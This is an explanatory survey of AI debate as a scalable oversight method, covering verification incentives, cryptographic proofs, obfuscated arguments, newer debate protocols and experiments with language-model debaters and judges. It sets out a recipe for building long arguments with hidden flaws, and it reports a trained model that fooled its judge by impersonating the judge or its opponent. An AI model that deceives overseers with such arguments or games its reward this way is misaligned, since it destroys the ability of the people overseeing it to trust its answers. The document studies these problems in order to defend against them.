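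Another remedy is to plant wrong answers for checkers to find. Teutsch and Reitwießner's system, TrueBit, pays the party doing the computation to submit a wrong answer about once in a thousand tasks, and pays a jackpot to whoever spots it. At that rate, a check that costs $10,000 needs a jackpot of at least $10 million. They estimated that paying for verification would add 5 to 50 times the cost of the task. A city buying one flood barrier can't spread a jackpot over a thousand contracts, but an AI developer running many training debates could plant false results more easily.

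The city could instead pay Bob to run Alice's simulation and submit a fingerprint of his final state before she reveals hers. He would then earn his fee whether or not she lied. Rollup designers have proposed similar payments and tests. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes a scheme called *RAT*, which tests validators at random and fines those who don't respond correctly in time.

Paying for several checks may buy only one, because two firms could share a single run. Similarly, one rollup operator can register under many names and submit the same work for each. Anchuri and colleagues show that if the total reward doesn't fall as more names join, an arrangement with one name per operator can support at most 1 + 2d/c operators, where c is the cost of running the computation and d is the extra cost of each name. On Arbitrum, the limit was two operators at the default settings. Requiring more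 separate work for each name raised it to 29.

Rewards for catching lies also encourage fraud. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) describes a liar who uses a second account to challenge its own false claim, and so avoids any loss. Mamageishvili and Felten mention the usual precaution of paying the challenger only part of the forfeited deposit and destroying the rest. A city that offered a reward for exposing Alice would likewise need to know that she didn't secretly own the firm collecting it.

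### Proofs that need no rival

Alice can use cryptography to attach a short proof to her result. Anyone can check the proof much faster than they could repeat the computation, so her rival does not need to run the computation to verify the result.

Roughly, the method turns Alice's run into a long list of numbers that must satisfy certain equations if every step is correct. It then treats the numbers as points on a curve, which makes errors easy to find. Suppose the list has a million numbers and one is false. Checking one number at random would find the false one only once in a million tries. But the curves through the correct list and the false list are different polynomials of degree less than a million, so they can agree at fewer than a million points. If the arithmetic allows 2^64 points, a check at one random point misses the difference less than once in ten trillion tries. The cryptography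 commits Alice to her curve before she learns which point the checker will pick.

The main drawback is the cost of making the proof. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues said it was at least 10,000 times the cost of running the program. At that rate, proving a $10,000 simulation would cost $100 million, whereas Bob could repeat it for $10,000. They cite 2024 systems that took over a minute to prove one pass through a neural network with 125 million parameters and about 15 minutes to prove one step of training it.

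Proofs for blockchains have become fast enough for routine use. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* reported that a test on one of Ethereum's trial networks had produced more than 36,000 proofs using 16 graphics cards. The same month, according to EconoTimes' *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving*, the developer ZKsync said that a single graphics processor had proved 7,200 consecutive blocks, about a day's worth, 99% of them in under ten seconds.

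Rollups are starting to rely on such proofs instead of waiting for a challenger. In May 2026, the rollup Base began combining them with attestations from secure hardware, as The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization* reports. When both agree, users can withdraw their money in as little as one day. Optimism (2026) plans to make proofs standard in its software, which many rollups use. But blocks are small computations that ordinary computers can repeat, so these speeds don't show that proving a six-week simulation would be practical.

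A zero-knowledge proof also hides the inputs. The prover mixes in random numbers so that the proof reveals only that the statement is true. *Ethereum Foundation launches zkAPI to let users pay for AI models* (Abrams, 2026) describes a system that uses this idea to let people pay for AI services anonymously. The insurer in the earlier example could publish a fingerprint of its secret model and prove that this model, applied to the public mortality tables, gives the premium it quoted. Its rival would learn nothing else about the model. A supplier could similarly prove that the average in its scrap log is below one in a thousand without showing the log. Debaters would then have one less reason to withhold evidence, because their rivals would not see it.

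### True calculations from false inputs

Such a proof shows only that a certain program, given certain inputs, produced a certain result. If the supplier typed false numbers into its scrap log, it can still give a valid proof that their average is low. Hiding the inputs makes this worse, because a rival that could have spotted an implausible entry never sees it. The buyer can require a weighing machine or an independent laboratory to sign each entry digitally, and the proof can then cover the signatures too. But an auditor still has to check that the machine weighs all the scrap.

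The model can also be wrong. Alice's simulation may assume that the seabed is firm clay when much of it is loose sand. A perfect proof of her arithmetic would not reveal this, and neither would bisection, since Bob would get the same result from the same program. But Bob can still point to the sand in the survey the city gave them both. The judge might understand that objection without following any of the computation.

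Alice can mislead the city even with true inputs and a reasonable model if she chooses which result to report. Suppose her simulation generates storms at random, and a weak wall passes the city's test in one run out of ten. If she runs it twenty times, she has an 88% chance of getting at least one pass, and she can then prove that the passing run was computed correctly without mentioning the others. The city can prevent this by choosing the random numbers itself after she has committed to a design, and by allowing her only one run.

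## Long arguments in which neither side can find the error

Alice could mislead the city about her flood barrier because she knew things about her simulations that Bob didn't. She would lose that advantage if both debaters had the same information and computing power. But researchers at OpenAI held debates between people and found that a dishonest debater can still win under those conditions.

### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

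*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. Two debaters who understood a problem, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, tried to convince a judge who didn't understand it. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

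The team wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, not a small statistical edge, so it aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. The early debates missed this target, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and used ambiguous words. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, one debater argued that the iceberg displaces more water once the air escapes, so the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water, because it sinks lower, but the ice and air together don't. The debater could switch between these two meanings of "the iceberg" depending on which part of the argument came under attack.

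The team therefore changed the rules so that each debater stated a few short claims and objected to the other's, and the next round dealt with only one disputed claim. This continued until the judge had a single narrow point to decide. The rules also let a debater question a copy of its opponent, which human teammates had to play. But an honest debater could expose a false argument under these rules only if it knew which claim to attack.

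In one debate, Barnes argued both sides of whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She was confident that it must if there is no friction, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer using Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure. By that argument, the pressure differs between the pipes, so water squirts further from one of them. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step.

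The rules told judges to accept an argument if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it, so they would have had to accept the false argument. Barnes and colleagues called this the long computation problem. A judge might have found the point about perpetual motion more convincing, but they didn't want to rely on that, because the judge would then be weighing two large arguments against each other, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

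### How to build an argument with a hidden flaw

A year later, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could apparently do this for every physics question they had been studying. They called the results obfuscated arguments. Such an argument is long and leads to a false conclusion, but only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which, even if both know that the conclusion is false.

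The recipe is fairly simple:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that this claim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Repeat the procedure for the claims you now have to defend.

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, which shows how hard the flaw is to find. Suppose F is the false answer and A is a statement with an even chance of being true. The debater claims both A and "if A, then F". If A is false, only the first claim is false, because logicians count "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false. If A is true, only the second claim is false. The debater doesn't know which of the two is false. The debater can split both claims again in a similar way, and only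 one of the resulting four will be false. After ten rounds of splitting, only one of the 1,024 claims is false.

If Bob can check ten of these claims, he has about a 1% chance of finding the false one. By the earlier formula for an opponent's silence, a judge who was 50% confident in the argument should become only 50.2% confident when Bob finds nothing. The judge can't reject long arguments outright, because honest ones can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest arguments about the physics puzzles as trees of claims, and each tree had around 30 claims when less than half of it was filled in. To side with the honest debater at the end of a branch, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim.

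Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has published. Alice claims that it is prime. Bob can show that it isn't, because quick tests can do this without finding the factors. Alice then splits her claim in two, saying that the number has no factor below X and none above X. She chooses X so that a factor seems about equally likely to lie on either side. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which.

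Bisection doesn't help here because it requires each party to work out the correct state at the halfway point, and Bob can't do the equivalent. If he could always tell which half of a range contained the smaller factor, he could factor the number with about a thousand such answers. Alice can't tell which half either, so she isn't hiding the answer from him.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work in a real debate. Bob could explain that mistakes in his proof would be easy to find, whereas factors are hard to find, so failing to find a mistake supports his case much more than failing to find factors supports hers. The physics arguments were harder to discredit in this way, because an experienced physicist might feel that an approach was going wrong but be unable to justify that feeling to a layperson.

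The evidence is limited. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The questions also all came from physics, but a debater could use the same method in any subject with a supply of plausible claims.

### What debaters with limited power can support

Irving and colleagues avoided this problem in their PSPACE result by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. With that power, Bob would factor RSA-2048 and point to the false claim. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real AI debaters could often find such errors with clever shortcuts, even when the full argument was far too long to write down, but they came to think this was too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters can run only polynomial-time computations, the judge can trust only conclusions in a complexity class called MA.

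MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who may be lying, writes out a complete proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, possibly making random choices as he does so. A yes-or-no problem belongs to MA if, whenever the answer is yes, some proof would convince Arthur more than two thirds of the time, and whenever the answer is no, every proof would convince him less than a third of the time.

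One reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge can follow, and then quote from each other's. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out, which is the MA limit again. Barnes and Christiano also note that, with enough computing power to check every step, a program trained to imitate a human checker could go through both arguments without any debate.

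This is a serious restriction because experts are often right about things they couldn't prove to a layperson line by line. An engineer who has built forty sea walls may have good reason to distrust Alice's design long before the engineer could write an argument the city council could follow. Much of what an AI model learns from data may also be correct but hard to prove in this way.

### Why a reward for checking doesn't help

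Alice knew the true result of her six-week simulation, and Bob could have learned it by paying for his own run, so an adjournment or a share of her deposit would have helped him. With an obfuscated argument, Alice knows her conclusion is false but knows no more than Bob about where the argument fails, so he can't find the error by questioning her. A larger reward won't help him either if the search would take longer than anyone can wait.

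In the forum's argument from private computation, one debater runs a calculation that the other doesn't (premise 2b). An obfuscated argument causes a similar problem without that premise. Bob can't refute the claim during the debate, even though both sides started with the same facts and did the same amount of work. So debate can still fail when the AI debaters have no secrets from each other.

### Writing out every step

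The most direct answer is to make Alice write out everything. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a protocol around this idea:

1. Alice writes out every step of her work, in steps that a person could judge.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and ignores the rest.

The honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also stays the same however long the work is.

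Suppose a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, and wants studies with clear flaws left out. Alice excludes one study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would call it flawed. If Bob disputes this, raters judge only that study. Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

She gives a probability because people disagree about such things, but small errors in the predictions can add up. If a review depends on 1,000 judgements and each prediction is off by a tenth of a percentage point, the conclusion could in the worst case be completely different. The protocol therefore requires a limit, K, on how much the result can change for a given error in the predictions. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of K. Even when K is 1, the published version uses roughly 20 million ratings of the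 disputed step, though a version designed for practical use could presumably use far fewer.

In principle, the judge's attention needn't limit debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of a debate a judge has to read. For a calculation of about a million elementary logical operations, 23 bits are enough, and most of them identify the operation Bob disputes. But this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't explain how Bob finds the bad step.

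In the 2023 protocol, Bob can find the error because Alice has written everything down and he can check all of it. The follow-up post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers arguments that are too long to write out. An AI may reach an answer in a few steps by using rules of thumb from its training, while a justification that people could follow might be as long as all its training data. Alice could shorten the written argument by expanding only the steps that Bob disputes. If her reasoning has 1,000 steps and each takes 1,000 simpler steps to justify, the full version has a million steps, but she would write only 2,000 if Bob disputed one step. This works if Bob knows which of the first 1,000 steps to dispute. If neither of them knows, Bob can't find the error, as with RSA-2048.

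The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can really solve the kind of problem her argument relies on. For example, if she says she can tell that RSA-2048 has no factor below X, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask her the same question about the product. He knows the answer because he chose the primes, so in this case private information helps the honest side. The test works only for some kinds of problem.

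### Betting on where the flaw is

In prover-estimator debate, which researchers first proposed in 2025, Bob estimates probabilities and no longer has to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the process repeats until a person judges one small claim directly. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error if she gets its direction right, and she loses the same amount if she gets it wrong.

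Suppose Alice's false conclusion rests on ten subclaims, nine of them true, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. These statements are consistent with each other and with his view that the conclusion is false. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 10 points the nine times in ten that she is right and loses 90 points the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Saying that 90% is too high is no better. Her obfuscation no longer helps her because it hides the flaw from her as well.

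Bob gets the good probabilities he needs by consulting Alice's own strategy many times. The proof shows that he can choose probabilities that Alice, on average, can't distinguish from the truth. The computation this takes rises steeply with the number of subclaims. It includes a factor of 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each claim must split into only a few parts.

An honest argument is at a disadvantage when it needs every step. Suppose the conclusion depends on ten subclaims, all of them true. A dishonest Bob can say that exactly one is false without saying which, giving each a 90% probability of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points off on each subclaim, so Alice gains little by correcting him. After another round of the same trick, he may be only one point off.

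The protocol therefore works only if an honest Alice can find a stable argument. An argument is stable with parameter ρ (rho) if errors of up to ε in the probability of each subclaim change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. With ten subclaims, ρ is 10 if the conclusion needs all of them, and about 4 if it needs only a majority and two thirds of them are true. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so a late correction outweighs anything Alice lost earlier.

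If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, the protocol rejects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error, since the judge couldn't have told these arguments from false ones. One wrong step can ruin a mathematical proof, so they suggest that debaters might give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical subclaims. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with false answers to some.

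Three of the authors found that the main theorem in the earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 revision corrects this.

### How sensitivity sets the cost

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 handles the same class of arguments, but its guarantee holds for each question instead of on average. Without estimating any probabilities, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. The odds of picking each subclaim depend on how much the conclusion relies on it.

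The earlier example about published papers shows how much sensitivity matters. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers support her, one random check catches a lie with probability at least 1/4, but if she says that 50 out of 99 do, Bob must check all 50 to be sure of catching one.

The table covers the cases between these two, for 99 papers of which at least 50 must support the claim. The sensitivity ρ is one divided by the lowest possible chance of catching a lie with one check. The last column shows ρ³, which determines the amount of work needed when each paper's entry depends on a similar vote, and each entry in that vote depends on another.

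| Papers said to support the claim | Fewest false entries if the claim is false | Chance that one check finds one | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 | 59 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 | 162 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 | 770 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 | 125,000 |

If Alice's current claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim to pursue. After d rounds, the chance that he is still pursuing a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d, and the judge will then catch it. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so Alice would usually survive a single debate with a false claim. But an honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss discredits her, and 192 debates would catch a liar about 95% of the time. Checking every entry at the bottom of the tree would take 970,299 checks.

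The judge therefore needs roughly ρ^d human judgements, and Li and colleagues proved that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better. If every split in the argument has sensitivity at least ρ, a judge who can see the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help still needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d human judgements to be right 95% of the time, which is 58 in the example with three rounds. The proof assumes that one can ask a person questions but can't inspect how the person reaches the answers, so a better protocol would have to use more information about human judgement than the answers alone. Li and colleagues also wonder whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

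### Agents that didn't learn the game

These theorems describe debaters who play well, but training may not produce them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Their main experiment used a one-billion-parameter model for both roles, and a stronger model judged the final claims. They trained the estimator to match the judge's verdicts and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors.

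Neither role improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted from the question, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50% even though it had access to the whole passage.

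Guan and Hou describe the outcome as degenerate strategies that either exploit the estimator's weaknesses or collapse into uninformative play. Their measurements fit collapse better than exploitation, since the prover's behaviour barely changed after training. They blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach, and deny that scale alone explains it. But they acknowledge that their models were small and their debates shallow, and that they never measured obfuscation. The experiment shows that weak models failed to learn the game, but provides little evidence about how much stronger models would play it. It supports the view in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) that theories of how to supervise advanced AI should centre on learning.

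### What both sides must be able to look up

All three protocols assume that both debaters have the same question, the same background material and the same source of human judgement. The judge consults that source by asking people, while the debaters predict what people would say. A fact that only Alice knows affects each protocol differently.

Private information breaks doubly-efficient debate, because Bob has to recognise a wrong step when he sees one. If a step reports the scrap rate at Alice's factory, he cannot tell whether to dispute it. If one of 1,000 such steps is false and he has to guess which, he will nearly always guess wrong.

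Prover-estimator debate has a different weakness. Bob's defence works because he can consult Alice's strategy and so allow for anything she knows, which a rival supplier can't do. If Alice secretly knew which of her ten subclaims was false, she could pick it, say that Bob's 90% estimate was too high and collect a large reward, even though her answer to the main question was wrong.

The protocol of Li and colleagues works better, because Bob needs to understand only the structure of Alice's argument. Suppose she says that 66 of her factory's 99 weekly scrap logs meet the buyer's standard, when most of the 99 don't. Bob knows nothing about the factory, but he can pick one of the 66 at random, and the buyer can send an inspector to find out what the factory scrapped that week. At least 17 of the 66 must fail the standard, so the chance of catching her is at least a quarter. This depends on the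 inspector being able to establish the truth, so it wouldn't work for a dispute about solvent that went into the river years ago.

But the buyer could also pick a log at random without Bob. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) make a related proposal in *How to Avoid Debate*. They object that debate needs two AI models of equal ability, one of which is truthful, and they replace the pair with a single model that must prove its result to the judge. If a small share of wrong answers from people or databases would not change the result, the judge can spot-check the answers. The number of checks depends on how large that share can be, not on how long the computation is. Chen, Kalai and Xi require the whole computation to be fixed in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice choose her subclaims as the debate goes on.

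Neither approach works when one wrong answer would overturn the result, because the judge would have to check every answer. A rival who knew which answer was wrong would be most valuable in these cases, but in an obfuscated argument no rival knows which one it is.

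## AI debaters that share the same information

The usual reply to the supplier objection is that an AI developer who sets up a debate controls both sides. A supplier can't easily show its rival everything it knows about its own factory, and has good reasons not to. But the developer can give both debaters the same documents and even make them copies of one model, so that Bob knows whatever Alice knows.

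### Copies of one model

Irving and colleagues suggest giving both debaters the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a neural network), mainly to keep the debaters equally strong. A commenter in the forum thread about their paper doubted that this was a large advantage, because one model can be better at arguing one side of a question than the other.

The developer could also let each debater see the other's activations, the numbers a network computes internally. Irving and colleagues propose a version in which Bob sees Alice's activations from her earlier turns. Training treats these as fixed inputs so that Alice doesn't learn to shape them to manipulate Bob's moves. They expect this access to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute."

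Suppose Bob can tell from Alice's activations that she is lying about a test result. The judge can't read activations, so Bob still needs evidence to back up his denial. But he now knows where to look for it, which a rival supplier often doesn't.

To test how far shared knowledge helps, a critic of debate imagined an inventor showing your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You object that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but your boss doesn't know the physics and is convinced when the inventor plugs in a lamp and it lights up. A defender of debate replied that AI debaters are meant to be copies of one model with exactly the same information. You would then know how the trick worked, and if the box contained a battery, you could say where to find it.

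The defender accepted two limits. First, if the inventor sincerely believes the box works, its copy will too, and the debate won't expose the mistake. On this view, debate should produce the best answer the model's knowledge allows, which may not be true. Second, both debaters may know that the box can't work without being able to find the flaw in the inventor's case. This is an obfuscated argument, and shared knowledge doesn't solve it.

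You could also wipe the inventor's memory of the debate and ask it whether perpetual motion is possible, and it would probably say no. The critic objected that this is equally true of both debaters, since they are the same model. The reply was that only a dishonest debater has to change its answer from one context to another.

### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes and colleagues turned this idea into a rule, which they call cross-examination:

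1. Alice makes a claim, an objection or an answer.
2. Later, in place of an argument, Bob writes a question about it, of at most 200 characters.
3. The system restores a copy of Alice as she was just after she wrote the original text. The copy knows nothing of what has happened since.
4. The copy answers, also in at most 200 characters.
5. Bob can ask the same question about ten times, with a fresh copy each time, and choose which answer to show the judge.

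The rule is meant to stop a debater from shifting between two meanings of a word. Suppose Alice claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. She says that five of them are no greater than 10, because there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, 5 and 7, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, there is only one. Without cross-examination, she could wait to see which part of the argument Bob attacked and then choose the meaning that defended it. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the attack must choose a meaning without knowing which part to defend, and Bob can then attack whichever part its answer makes false.

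In theory, cross-examination greatly extends what a debate can settle. The PSPACE result covers long computations only if a description of the computer's memory at any step is short enough to fit in the debate. When the memory is too large for that, Alice can describe the halfway state so vaguely that it seems to fit both halves of the computation she claims took place. Cross-examination raises the limit to NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Researchers believe this class is larger than PSPACE.

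The proof works by treating the answers of Alice's earliest copies as a complete record of the computation. Bob could ask such a copy about any single bit of memory at any step. Suppose that for each bit there is one answer the copies give more than half the time. Those answers together describe the whole run, and since Alice's final result is false, the record must contain a wrong step. Bob steers the debate to that step, which involves only a few bits. If Alice now states those bits as they stand in the record, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If she changes one, Bob puts the question to ten early copies. The chance that at least one contradicts her is above 99.9%. (If the copies have no consistent answer, he can show that instead.)

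Bob can steer towards the wrong step only if he already knows what the copies would say, because the record is far too long for him to find out by asking. Barnes and colleagues therefore assume that the two debaters are copies of each other and that each knows everything the other knows. They also assume that both can handle exponentially large objects, which real debaters can't.

Letting Bob choose among ten answers can make an honest debater look inconsistent. If an honest Alice's copies each have a 5% chance of misreading a question, Bob has about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer that seems to contradict her. A judge who knew Bob had picked the worst of ten answers would discount it, but would also discount some real contradictions.

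Training could also be unstable. A dishonest debater needs its copies to agree with each other but surprise its opponent, which is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but can't confer in secret. Any reasoning that lets a player predict its partner also lets the other team predict them both. Barnes and colleagues think the game may have no equilibrium.

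### Substitutes for copies in human debates

Nobody can restore a physicist to how she was twenty minutes ago, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes for debates between people.

They call one of these good-faith backtracking. If Bob asks about an earlier statement and Alice's answer surprises him, they return to the round in which she made it. She confirms how she will answer the question, and they replay the debate from there, with Bob free to make different moves. Once they complete a debate without going back, each must have been able to predict the other's answers to every question they wanted to use. The debaters have to cooperate, because one who was losing could keep going back forever. They also have to tell each other enough to avoid constant surprises.

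If two suppliers debated, nearly every answer one gave about its factory would surprise the other. Each return to an earlier round would give the other supplier another claim, true or false, that it couldn't check. The procedure also tests only whether a debater gives consistent answers. A supplier that always says it scraps one part in a thousand would pass, whatever the true figure is.

The other substitute uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning to suit the debate, he can challenge her answer. Alice's partner then comes in, reads only what came before that answer, and gives her own. Bob's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one came from Alice's partner. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins.

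Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this method when they described it. A reader pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team that expected to lose would benefit from issuing a challenge. Another reader suggested limiting challenges to yes-or-no questions and giving Bob the win whenever the two answers differed, but conceded that Bob could then ask a question so obscure that two honest teammates would disagree.

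Private knowledge makes the method unreliable, both for catching lies and for clearing honest people. Teams of two can catch somebody who is improvising, but a company has time to prepare its lies. If two employees agreed on a false scrap rate the day before, they will give the same answer and the challenge will fail. Two honest employees may give different answers because only one of them works on the factory floor.

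### What debaters and judges could check in experiments

In the 2018 digit game, both debaters saw the whole image and neither could fake a pixel, but the judge was still wrong at least 11% of the time. The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues point out that an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white, but the rules let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. So a debater who knew the truth sometimes lost because it couldn't show the relevant evidence.

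Later experiments used stories. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), people debated questions about a passage that both debaters could read and the judge couldn't. The debaters could show the judge quotations that the system certified as genuine, so the judge had to take their word only for how to interpret the text. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) summarises the result as positive for skilled human debaters but not for GPT-4. Parrish and colleagues had earlier tried debates of one or two turns about similar passages, which didn't significantly improve human judges' accuracy.

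*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate has less of an advantage in this line of work when the judge can see the passage. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, rather than from the judge reasoning better about it. This helps a buyer who could check a supplier's records but doesn't know which ones to read, though it doesn't help with records that only one side has.

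None of these experiments gave one debater a fact that the other lacked. A more recent one kept the debaters' knowledge equal but varied how much the judge could check. The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, which could both see the description, debated each question, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge couldn't see the description, but in some versions it could ask another model a limited number of yes-or-no questions about whether the description supported a statement.

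Allowing more questions didn't always reduce the judge's errors. With no questions allowed, the dishonest debater fooled a judge of the same size as the debaters in 1.9% of debates. That rose to 8.8% with one question and 9.4% with two, then fell to 5.3% with five. With 20 questions, the judge made no mistakes in 39 debates. A smaller judge with eight billion parameters was wrong 18.6% of the time without questions and 26.1% of the time with two.

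The larger judge's new mistakes came mostly from bad answers to good questions. In one case, it asked whether the text said that somebody had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the penalty was paid and didn't mention a dispute, but the answer was no, which made a truthful debater look like a liar. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then trusted the rest of that debater's argument. A buyer who pays for a single audit could make the same mistake if the supplier can talk mostly about its strongest records.

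The larger judge did well without any access to the facts, but in the published sample debate the dishonest side didn't invent much. It conceded that iron output had risen, as the honest side said, and argued that this was misleading. A liar willing to make up production figures might have done better, especially against an opponent who couldn't look them up.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

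In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the debaters and the judge saw the same problem and proposed answer, and the debaters differed from the judge only in ability. A strong model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem. Another instance of that model acted as critic and gave reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, which researchers call consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

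*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems, for a total of eight combinations. The table shows the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. Accuracy can be high even for a judge that accepts every answer. If Opus 4.5 had accepted every answer, it would have been right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 would have been only 0.378.

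| Task | Debaters | Judge | Answer alone | Answer and its author's defence | Debate with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
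| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight as successes because debate beat consultancy. For gpt-oss on mathematics, though, the judge did just as well from the answer alone, so the critic only undid the harm done by the one-sided defence. The clearest gains were in logic and in code with the larger Qwen models, where debate raised ordinary accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, mostly by helping the judge reject wrong answers. Nearly all of this improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

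Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. When debate failed on code, the judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion. In a sample of correct verdicts, Elasky and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 82% of those it reached with only the proposer, but in 31% of those it reached after a full debate.

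Even the better judges may rely heavily on the critic. Qwen3.5-35B's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is mostly accepting what the critic says. If so, a critic could probably deceive the judge easily about something only the critic knew.

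These critics had no reason to lie, because they were free to agree with the proposer. One reader said the setup sounded more like assisted grading than adversarial debate. The critic and judge always came from the same model family and may share blind spots.

### Training both sides from one model

Kenton and colleagues trained one Gemini model to play both Alice, who solves competition mathematics problems, and her adversary Bob, who argues that her solution is wrong. A weaker Gemini model judged whether Alice's final answer was correct, and each side's reward depended on the verdict. For comparison, they trained a model to satisfy the same judge without an opponent.

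Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained passages in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob, and her accuracy fell from its peak of 72.6%. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without Bob. The gain at the peak is small, but a developer who can't measure accuracy won't know when to stop training, so avoiding the later decline may matter more.

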